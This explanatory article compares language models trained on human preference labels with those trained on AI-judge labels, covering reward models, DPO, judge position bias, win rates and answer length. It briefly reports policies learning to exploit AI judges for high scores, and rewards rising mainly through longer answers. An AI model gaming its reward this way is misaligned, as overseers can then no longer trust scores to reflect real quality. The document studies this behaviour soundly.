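# How models trained on human preference labels differ in behavior from models trained on AI preference labels

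## How do preference labels change a model's behavior?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect judgments, called preference labels, about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then train the model to produce more answers like the better ones. People supplied the labels for the first well-known assistants built this way, including OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, and the method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

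Collecting labels from people is slow and expensive, so researchers tried using a second language model as the labeler. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, trained a model on a mixture of human and AI labels. Training on a model's labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the model that supplies them is called an AI judge. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) put the price of 1,000 labels at about $300 from crowdworkers and $6 from prompted commercial models. The savings are worthwhile only if the resulting model behaves as well as one trained on human labels, which depends on how training turns labels into behavior.

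### From two answers to one label

The process starts with a base policy, which is a model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers, after which it can follow instructions reasonably well. Dubois and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 examples and had it answer each of 10,000 further instructions twice. The two answers to a prompt generally differ because the model samples them from its probabilities. A labeler then reads both and picks one.

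Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that politics can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The human labeler preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious, but the label doesn't show which of those properties decided it. The model has to learn that from many pairs. If the preferred answers are longer often enough, the model will learn to write longer answers, whether or not any labeler cared about length.

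### Turning labels into rewards

In the classic version of the method, the next step is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparisons. If answers A and B to some prompt have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

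$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Only the gap between the rewards matters here. Adding 5 to every reward would leave every predicted preference as it was. Solving for the gap gives a conversion from label shares to rewards: if labelers choose A with probability p, then

$$r(A)-r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even split gives a gap of zero, a 55 to 45 preference gives ln(55/45), or about 0.20, and a 90 to 10 preference gives about 2.20.

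Training the reward model means searching for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Datasets seldom contain the same pair many times, so in practice the share of labels favoring one answer comes from many similar pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun note that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, this training is logistic regression on the differences in features between the two answers. If people pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the reward model learns to add about 0.20 to the score for the extra length. If an AI judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the model learns to add about 0.41, so a difference of five percentage points in the labels about doubles the reward for length.

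### What training maximizes

The last step changes the policy itself. Simply chasing the highest reward would be risky, because the reward model has only learned from a limited range of answers and its scores become less trustworthy far from them. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from where it started. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

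$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

for each prompt x. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's answers y. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of new probability over old probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β is the optimization strength, and a larger β makes departures from the base policy cheaper.

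Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 0.20 and 0, and the base policy gives each a probability of one half. Moving to 60/40 in favor of the better answer raises expected reward by 0.02, and the divergence from the base policy is also about 0.02. The penalty for the move is the divergence divided by β. At β = 1, the penalty roughly cancels the gain, so the move is not worth making. At β = 10, with the same labels, the penalty falls to 0.002 and the policy should move well beyond 60/40.

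Many of the original papers use β for the inverse of the quantity it denotes here, the weight on the divergence, so a larger β means weaker optimization for the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) do this, as do Dubois and colleagues. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the divergence by β, so its setting of 0.05 corresponds to a strength of 19 in the notation above. Liu, Shi and Sun use β both for the weight on the divergence and, later in the same survey, for how reliably an annotator's choices follow the reward.

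Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by ten, so two training runs with the same β can optimize for reward with quite different strength if their reward models use different scales.

Reinforcement learning is one way to do this maximization. The policy repeatedly answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others. Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, an old and simple algorithm. Most others used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy.

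Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model. The objective has an exact solution, and from it they derived a way to write the reward gap between two answers in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Training can then fit the labels directly. With y₁ the preferred answer in a pair and y₂ the other, the quantity to minimize (with β as optimization strength) is

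$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the function 1/(1+e^(−z)) from the Bradley-Terry formula. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the other one less so, with the largest steps on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

DPO learns only from the answers already in the dataset. In reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on the labels scores new answers that no labeler saw, so the two methods can produce different behavior from the same labels. Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on five datasets with both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO models scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. A finding about label source under DPO may therefore not hold under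 reinforcement learning.

### How an AI judge labels a pair

Lee and colleagues describe the procedure in the most detail. They gave a general-purpose model (from Google's PaLM 2 family) a prompt containing instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text in question, and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2. In the version with reasoning, they first asked the model to explain which answer was better and why, then added its explanation to the prompt. The prompt ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". They took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescaled them to sum to one.

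The AI labeler then scored each pair again with the answers in the opposite order, and the two scores were averaged. If answer A gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.6. The reward model trained directly on these fractions. A single AI label of 0.6 implies a reward gap of 0.41. Human annotators usually just pick one answer, so a gap of that size shows up in human labels only across many similar pairs.

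The instructions given to an AI labeler also affect its labels. On summaries, labels from the plainest prompt matched the human choice 76.1% of the time. Agreement rose to 78.0% with detailed instructions plus reasoning, and fell to 69.8% with detailed instructions and eight worked examples. Some developers try to keep the instructions the same across labelers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI labelers nearly the same written guideline as its human annotators, along with up to eight example pairs. Because AI labels depend on both the model and the prompt, a result for one AI labeler is weak evidence about another.

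The pair has to be shown in both orders because judges tend to favor one position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position again 18% of the time and the smallest did so 56% of the time. Newer models also have this bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reported inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, found an average of 31% across eight judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash favored one position only slightly, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer in both orders on 794 pairs and the first answer in both orders on one pair.

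Averaging a judge's preferences over both answer orders removes its lean toward one slot, since two equally good answers end up at one half each. It also makes the judge less sensitive to differences in quality, an effect Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *OSCAR* for judges that rank models. If D is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second, then for nearly equal answers averaging multiplies the judge's log-odds by 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so it keeps only 36% of its sensitivity. The same arithmetic should apply to training, because a reward gap under Bradley-Terry is the same log-odds. A pair that deserved a gap of 0.20 would get about 0.07. Across a whole dataset, this would lower the reward scale and so weaken the push on the model at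 the same β. Dubois and colleagues instead put the two answers in random order and asked once, which turns the lean into noise.

### What different studies can show

Researchers have compared human and AI labels in several ways, and some of them say much less about the labels than they seem to.

A matched comparison changes only the labeler and keeps the prompts, candidate answers, base policy and training method the same, so any difference in behavior beyond the ordinary variation between training runs must come from the labels. Lee and colleagues came close to this by having PaLM 2 label pairs of answers from existing datasets that people had already labeled. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and ran the same reinforcement learning against both.

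The two training setups still differed in small ways. For the summarization task, the two reward models started from different checkpoints because each was more accurate that way. The researchers also relied partly on a language model's comparisons to choose the final version of each policy, so AI judgments influenced the human-label policy too. AlpacaFarm has a similar near-matched design, with crowdworkers and simulated annotators labeling answers from the same base policy, but Dubois and colleagues tuned the weight on the divergence separately for each run, using 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. This seems to put ten times more optimization pressure on the simulated side, but the effective difference may be smaller because they also flipped a quarter of the simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency, which shrinks the learned rewards. Either way, the two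 policies differ in more than their labels. The near-matched designs make both studies good evidence about cause, but they are weaker evidence about today's systems because they are old by the field's standards and trained small models.

Comparisons of whole datasets are more common and easier to run. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 public preference datasets, some labeled by humans and some by a model such as GPT-4. Their results can help a developer choose a dataset, but they don't isolate the effect of the labeler, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers, and size, which ranges from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. Even the two sets that originate in AlpacaFarm differ in size, with about 9,700 pairs in the human-labeled set and 19,500 in the GPT-4-labeled set.

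In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers split UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled throughout, by the source of its prompts. Models trained on two subsets of roughly 20,000 pairs each differed by 3.8 points on safety. Differences in prompts alone could therefore produce a gap of that size between a model trained on human labels and one trained on AI labels.

In a third setup, the judge scores the policy's answers directly during training, so there are no labels on pairs. Lee and colleagues asked the judge to rate each answer from 1 to 10 and used the average of the ten scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, as the reward. People cannot realistically rate every answer in a long training run, so there is no equivalent policy trained on human labels. A comparison with ordinary RLHF therefore changes both the source of the judgments and how they reach the policy. The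 second change matters on its own. When the same small judge was used in both runs, human evaluators preferred the directly scored policy to the one trained through a reward model 60% of the time.

Direct scoring can reveal how a policy learns to exploit a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained against AI judges tended to write outputs aimed at getting a high score, so the researchers added a rule and formatting guardrails to stop this. The study checks both its judges and its policies against a single stronger AI judge, which it treats as the gold standard, so it can detect a policy drifting away from that judge but not a fault that the stronger judge shares with the training judge. Because the study uses no human labels, it also cannot show whether training on them would have led to the same behavior.

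## Do people prefer models trained on human labels or on AI labels?

In the best-known test, a Google study by Lee and colleagues (2023, final version 2024), human raters split evenly between answers from a model trained on human labels and answers from one trained on AI labels. In AlpacaFarm, another experiment from 2023, the model trained on human labels led by about five points. On most tasks, either kind of label improved the model by much more than that, so the choice of labeler seems to matter less than whether to train on preference labels at all, at least for the small models these teams trained.

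### A tie on summaries and dialogue

Lee and colleagues worked on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and giving harmless answers in conversation. The human-labeled datasets held about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs for each dialogue task. PaLM 2 Large, the biggest model they used, supplied the AI labels, and they built the reward models and policies from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

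With the best prompt for each task, the AI labels matched the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpful pairs and 72.1% of harmless pairs. The 78.0% isn't quite comparable with the 73% to 77% rate at which human annotators agreed with each other on the same summary dataset, because it comes only from pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, which are presumably easier.

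For each of about 2,000 prompts, three raters ranked several trained policies' answers from best to worst, with no ties allowed. The raters agreed reasonably well, with a Kendall's W of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Raters preferred the AI-label policy's summary to the base policy's 71% of the time, and the human-label policy's summary 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct contests between the two trained policies, the AI-label policy won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. None of these gaps between the two policies is statistically significant. (For harmless dialogue the researchers used a different measure, and the AI-label policy did better on it.)

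The Bradley-Terry formula can be used to check roughly whether the win rates on summaries are consistent. The human-label policy's 73% win rate over the base policy corresponds to a reward gap of 0.99, and the AI-label policy's 71% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.90. Given these gaps, raters comparing the two policies directly would be expected to prefer the AI-label policy about 48% of the time, and they preferred it 50% of the time.

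If the 2,000 prompts were spread evenly over the three tasks, each head-to-head rate, including the 50%, would have a margin of error of up to about four points either way. That would rule out a 60 to 40 preference for either policy, but not a 53 to 47 preference. Results also varied between rating sessions. The same AI labeling recipe beat the base policy 71% of the time in the main evaluation and 67% in a side experiment, a larger gap than the two points between human and AI labels.

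The summary reward models started from different checkpoints, which is probably the smaller of the two flaws in the matching. The choice of checkpoint changed each reward model's accuracy by only about a point (79.3% versus 78.7% for human labels, 74.2% versus 73.0% for AI labels).

The AI judge's role in choosing the final policies is more worrying. For every training run, the judge compared four high-reward versions of the policy with the base policy, and the researchers read a dozen examples before keeping one version. If the judge steered both choices toward answers that AI judges like, the two final policies would be more alike than their labels alone would have made them, and a tie would be more likely.

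Reward models trained on human labels predicted unseen human labels more accurately than those trained on AI labels, by five percentage points on summaries and eight on helpful dialogue (76.0% against 67.8%). Some advantage is natural, since the test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels. It is surprising, though, that people did not prefer the policies trained with the more accurate reward models.

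Accuracy on individual pairs seems to be a poor guide to which policy people will prefer, judging by two side experiments on summaries. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from their plainest prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning. The plain prompt produced the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), yet raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small did the labeling, its labels matched human ones on only 62.7% of pairs, but the resulting policy still beat the base policy 68% of the time. One possible reason is that many of a reward model's mistakes fall on pairs where the two answers are nearly equally good, so those mistakes matter little.

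### A small lead for human labels in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so researchers could test training methods cheaply, using language models in place of human labelers. They also collected human labels to check that the substitution worked.

The human labelers were the 16 of 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk candidates who agreed with the researchers' own judgments more than 70% of the time. In this comparison, the AI labels came from GPT-4 with a single prompt. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other (66%).

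The researchers trained a policy on each set with PPO and had people compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on 805 instructions. The human-label policy won 55% of the time, the GPT-4-label policy 50%, and the base policy 44%. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the five-point gap between the human-label and GPT-4-label policies is about twice its own standard error. The gap is probably real, though it could be much smaller in a repeat of the experiment. Changing the method made a similar difference. When the researchers skipped PPO, sampled 16 answers from the base policy and kept the one that the human-trained reward model scored highest, the win rate was 51%.

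The choice of evaluators may partly explain why human labels won here and only tied at Google. Dubois and colleagues seem to have drawn their evaluators from the same small group of crowdworkers who had labeled the training pairs. A policy trained on the human labels would learn any tastes peculiar to that group and then be judged by people who shared them. Lee and colleagues used labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier from other annotators, so neither of their policies had this advantage.

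AlpacaFarm shows how much the choice of evaluator can matter. The main version of its simulated labels came from a pool of 13 AI annotators, with some random flips added. PPO on those labels raised the win rate against Davinci003 from 36.7% to 46.8% when AI annotators were the evaluators. When people evaluated the best policy from such training, it won 43% of the time, one percentage point below the base policy. Noise in the labels may explain why this policy did worse than the one trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, but it doesn't explain why AI and human evaluators judged the same kind of training so differently.

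The crowdworkers gave the 7-billion-parameter human-label policy a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues didn't believe their model was really better. They attributed the result to length, because they had asked ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters and both the human and AI annotators preferred longer answers.

### Rankings that put AI labels first

Ivison and colleagues later used DPO to train a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, on AlpacaFarm's published labels. They scored the results on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The policy trained on the human labels averaged 56.2, the one trained on the GPT-4 labels averaged 56.9, and the base policy, which had no preference training, averaged 56.8.

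This comparison can't settle much, because the GPT-4 set was twice the size of the human one and the extra 0.7 points could come from the extra data. Neither set changed the model's score by more than a fraction of a point, and the two policies differed by less than two points in every benchmark category. The test also used no human evaluators, so it measures skills rather than what people like. The same human labels had brought an 11-point gain in Dubois and colleagues' crowdworker evaluation, which used a different base policy, training method and measure.

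The full ranking of 14 datasets looks much more favorable to AI labels. The top three were all AI-labeled. Two versions of UltraFeedback averaged 61.0 and 60.3, and Nectar averaged 59.2. The best human-labeled sets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Nvidia's HelpSteer, came next at 58.1 and 58.0. Two sets of votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena came last, at 54.7 and 51.5.

The datasets differ in much more than who labeled them, so these results are not a clean comparison of human and AI labelers. The way of asking for a judgment also matters. UltraFeedback's two versions have the same number of pairs, but one picks the better answer by GPT-4's single overall score and the other by the average of its scores for separate qualities. Switching to separate scores added 0.7 points, as much as switching from crowdworkers to GPT-4 did in AlpacaFarm. HelpSteer also used separate scores, given by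 people, and training on its 9,270 pairs worked as well as training on HH-RLHF's 158,530.

The ranking also depends on the benchmarks. Chatbot Arena's low average comes almost entirely from safety, where training on the 2024 votes lowered the model's score from 91.8 to 58.1. On instruction following, the category closest to what ordinary users ask for, the two human-labeled Arena sets produced scores of 50.8 and 50.7, compared with 47.8 for Nectar, and only UltraFeedback did better.

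### How much the starting point matters

Most published successes with AI feedback don't include a policy trained on human labels for comparison. They report how much AI labels improved a model over its base policy, and that improvement depends heavily on how good the base policy was.

Developers of open models had commonly fine-tuned them on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them further on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this recipe with several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts, then ran DPO on the rest with labels from GPT-4 or Claude. The second stage raised the win rate of nearly every model by more than ten points.

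Then they fine-tuned the same models on answers written by GPT-4 or Claude, with no preference labels. These models matched or beat the ones trained on AI feedback. Adding preference training after this brought little or no further gain. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from using a judge that was stronger than the model that wrote the original training examples.

The test favored AI feedback, since the same model, with the same prompt, both labeled the training pairs and judged the final policies. Sharma and colleagues suggest the cause is that a label can only favor one of the answers being compared, and if a weak model wrote those answers, even the best may be mediocre. They illustrate this with a toy problem of 100 possible answers, in which a teacher's typical answer ranks around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Learning from labels on its own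 answers improves the student, but copying the teacher improves it more.

They warn against applying this to human feedback. People who write example answers at scale may lack the time or knowledge to write good ones, but they can still recognize a more detailed answer. Human comparisons can therefore teach a model something that human examples leave out, which would explain why RLHF has reliably improved on fine-tuning alone.

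In a matched experiment, the human-label and AI-label policies start from the same base, so a weak base doesn't favor either one. It does make a tie more likely, because it leaves room for obvious improvements that any competent labeler will favor. The Google summaries look like an example. The base policy had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, and raters preferred the AI-label and human-label policies to those human-written summaries 79% and 80% of the time. Labelers with quite different tastes could agree on most of that improvement. It is harder to say whether they would still produce equally popular policies from a much better base.

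### Comparisons since 2024

There seems to be no matched comparison from 2025 or 2026 in which people evaluated the results. Recent overviews still rely on the older work. The April 2026 statistical survey by Liu and colleagues repeats the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-style review from August 2026, cites the 2023 version of the Google study for the more cautious claim that AI feedback can be competitive in some settings.

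The closest newer test is by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a paper mainly about mixing the two kinds of labels. As a baseline, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with DPO on the same pairs labeled either by people or by GPT-4o. They used two datasets, HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries that Lee and colleagues had used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's on about 4,000 unseen prompts per dataset. It was told to favor concise answers and to give the ranking that most people would give.

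On summaries, the policy trained on the original human labels won 59.4% of the time and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels won 59.2%. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 51.0% and 49.2%, a gap that could be due to chance. Using the weaker GPT-4o mini as the labeler reduced the summary win rate to 56.4%, a larger drop than the one from replacing human labels with GPT-4o's.

In Xu and colleagues' headline figures, human labels have a much larger lead on HH-RLHF, 55.7% against 49.2%, but the researchers had changed some of those labels. They trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with, 25% of them on HH-RLHF and 20% on the summaries. They reasoned that many of these were annotators' mistakes, and the reversed labels did produce better policies. But because of the reversals, the 55.7% isn't a clean measure of human judgment.

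On HH-RLHF, the base policy was trained on the answers that human annotators had preferred, so it had already learned from the human labels before preference training began. That may be why neither set of labels improved it much.

| Study | Task | Evaluator | Compared with | Human-label policy | AI-label policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Summaries | People | Base policy | 73% | 71% |
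| Lee and colleagues | Helpful dialogue | People | Base policy | 64% | 63% |
| Dubois and colleagues | General instructions | People | Davinci003 | 55% | 50% |
| Xu and colleagues | Summaries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Base policy | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Base policy | 51.0% | 49.2% |

The human-label policy is ahead in every row, but only AlpacaFarm's gap is clearly larger than the noise. In Lee and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons, the AI-label policy won 50% and 52% of the time. Human labels seem to have had a slight edge or none. The AI judges all date from 2023 or 2024, and the much stronger ones available now might well close or reverse a gap this small, but nobody appears to have tested this with human evaluators.

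### What a 50% win rate can hide

A win rate averages over prompts and raters, so very different pairs of policies can have the same win rate. For example, a policy that wins on three quarters of factual questions and loses on three quarters of requests for advice has a 50% win rate if the test has equal numbers of each. The win rate is also 50% if half the raters like thorough answers, the other half like brief ones, and each policy has learned to please one group.

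Forced choices also push the win rate toward 50%. Lee and colleagues didn't allow ties, so raters had to rank one answer above the other even when the two were equally good, and such choices should split about evenly. If two policies are equally good on 80% of prompts and one of them wins 70% of the time on the other 20%, its overall win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%. That is right at the edge of the Google study's margin of error, even though the policy is clearly better on one prompt in five.

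Dubois and colleagues similarly warned that the pairwise comparisons in their own method don't explain how two models differ, even when people make them. Lee and colleagues read the summaries behind their 50% result and found that many were alike, but in some the human-label policy had invented a detail, and in others the AI-label policy wrote less fluently. They had annotators rank 70 pairs blind on accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference, though a sample that small could reliably detect only a large one.

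In the harmless dialogue task, Lee and colleagues had raters judge each answer separately as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and ranking them was nearly meaningless. The raters judged 88% of the AI-label policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the human-label policy's. This gap was far wider than any in the win rates.

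## Do the two kinds of model write answers of different length?

In Google's experiment on summaries, the two kinds of model wrote answers of almost the same length. The AI-label policy's summaries averaged 164 characters, the human-label policy's 161, and the base policy's 132. Preference training lengthened the summaries by more than 20%, while changing the labeler changed their length by about 2%. Lee and colleagues measured the summaries they sent to raters, after removing the extra periods and spaces that both trained policies often left at the end. An AI judge helped pick both final policies, which may have brought their lengths closer together, but probably not by enough to hide a gap as large as the increase over the base policy.

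Raters tend to like longer answers, so some of each policy's win rate over the base policy may come from length alone.

### Win rates at equal length

Lee and colleagues estimated how often each policy would have won if its answers had been the same length as its rival's. For each pair of policies, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a rater preferred policy A's answer to policy B's. Its only input is the length of A's answer divided by the length of B's. They then used the prediction for a ratio of 1.

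When adjusted for summary length, the AI-label policy's win rate over the base policy fell from 71% to 59%, and the human-label policy's fell from 73% to 61%. The corresponding Bradley-Terry reward gaps shrank from 0.90 to 0.36 and from 0.99 to 0.45, so more than half of each policy's advantage was associated with length. The AI-label policy's win rate against the human-label policy fell from 50% to 47%.

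Length mattered less in helpful dialogue. Correcting for it lowered the win rate over the base policy from 63% to 61% for the policy trained on AI labels and from 64% to 61% for the policy trained on human labels. The head-to-head rate went from 52% to 50%. Length mattered more on Stanford Human Preferences, another dataset that Lee and colleagues tried, where neither policy improved meaningfully on the base policy after the correction.

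The length-corrected figures could understate how much the policies improved. A longer summary may be better because it covers more of the post, and the regression can't separate that from a preference for length itself. Lee and colleagues also point out that the method works only if the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference.

Correcting for length with a plain ratio can bias the result. Suppose policy A's answer is twice as long as B's in half the pairs and half as long in the rest, and raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time. The two policies are equally good and equally wordy, so a fair correction should give 50%. But the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, and a regression fitted to them predicts that A wins only 47% of the time at a ratio of 1. By symmetry, it predicts 47% for B too. Using the logarithm of the ratio would fix this. The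 drop from 50% to 47% on summaries could be partly an artifact of the plain ratio, and it is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that raters prefer models trained on human labels when answers are equally long.

### Growth under both kinds of label in AlpacaFarm

Answers grew much more in AlpacaFarm, where the base policy's answers averaged 278 characters. Dubois and colleagues measured average answer length after training on human labels and after training on simulated labels from their pool of AI annotators.

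| Method | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 samples | 479 | 483 |
| Best of 16 samples | 565 | 571 |
| Best of 128 samples | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |

All of these lengths are in characters. The study's main text gives the average length after PPO as 637 "tokens", but the appendix gives the same number in characters, for 20 steps of PPO on simulated labels.

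In the PPO row, answers are much longer with AI labels, but this may be only because the run on simulated labels had a much smaller penalty for diverging from the base policy. Length also depends on when training stops. On human labels, the average was 683 characters after 40 steps and fell to 496 after 200, while on simulated labels it rose between steps 20 and 80.

The best-of-n rows make a cleaner comparison because this method keeps the sampled answer that the reward model scores highest, so neither β nor the scale of the rewards has any effect. With 4 or 16 samples, the reward model trained on simulated labels chose answers 1% longer than the human-trained one did, and with 128 samples it chose answers 4% longer. These gaps are close to the 2% gap in Google's summaries.

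### Do people or AI judges reward length more?

The labels in AlpacaFarm show the same pattern. Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%, which correspond to reward gaps of 0.49 and 0.58 in favor of the longer answer. The researchers told one of the 13 simulated annotators to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones, so the simulated annotators' average partly reflects those instructions.

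Newer studies in which people and AI judges compare the same pairs of answers mostly find a larger gap. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators and twelve AI judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for the people, and ten of the twelve judges favored length more than the people did. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people.

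In PRIMEAPE, AI judges and people favored the longer answer on overall quality about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but judges favored it 9.1 points more often than people did when one answer was at least twice as long. So if a base policy writes two answers of similar length, an AI judge's labels may reward length barely more than human labels would. The judge's preference for length would matter more in later rounds of training, or if the pairs came from different models. Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content vary together in their data, so the judges may be responding to something else in the longer answers.

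Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, reached the opposite conclusion. They modeled an AI judge's score as the human preference score plus adjustments for features of the answer, such as its length, sentiment and formatting. All six of their judges scored longer answers lower than people did, both on Chatbot Arena votes and on the benchmark BigGen Bench. The effect on Chatbot Arena was about four times as large for GPT-4.1-nano as for GPT-4.1.

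These results may be less contradictory than they look. Mikhailov and colleagues counted how often each side chose the longer answer, while Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the effect of length with other features held fixed. The judges in the second study liked bold text more than people did, so if long answers contain more bold text, a judge could pick the longer answer more often overall and still have a negative adjustment for length itself.

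The human labelers also differ. PRIMEAPE's annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each example and checked facts when needed, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena vote however they like. Nathan Lambert (2026) argues in a textbook on RLHF that longer answers can seem more thorough to people who evaluate them quickly. So whether AI labels reward length more than human labels do probably depends on who supplied the human labels.

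Newer judges and reward models don't always favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on 50 answers paired with longer versions that elaborated without adding facts, and on 25 complete answers paired with copies cut to about 40% of their length. A Claude model slightly preferred the originals to the longer versions, but picked the complete answer over the cut copy 96% of the time.

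*One Bias After Another* (2026) includes a similar test of reward models on school math problems, using solutions rewritten to be two to three times longer. DeBERTa, the smallest and oldest type of model tested, chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The four newer reward models did better when the correct solution was concise. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, chose correctly 84.9% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 71.0% when it was wordy. Training against such a model could make math answers shorter.

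### Does a taste for length carry over into the policy?

A small preference for length in the labels can produce very long answers, and the size of the preference is a poor predictor of how much longer answers become. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three preference datasets. People labeled the pairs in WebGPT, a question-answering set. The labels in Stack, a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, came from upvotes. RLCD's creators prompted a model to write a good answer and a bad one for each pair, and those prompts determined the labels.

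| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Length before PPO (tokens) | Length after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

To get the last column, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and checked how much the reward rose within each group. WebGPT's labels favored length the least, yet its policy grew the most, and almost all of its higher reward came from writing more. (Stack's answers were already near the length limit, which partly explains their small growth.)

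Singhal and colleagues trace this to the reward model. It had trouble learning from most of the training pairs, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. WebGPT's reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of unseen labels, compared with 80% for RLCD's. Reward models may rely more on length when a labeler's other preferences are hard to learn. If so, an AI judge that favors length slightly more than people do, but is much more consistent about everything else, could even lead to shorter answers. None of the three datasets had labels from an AI judge, though, so this remains a guess.

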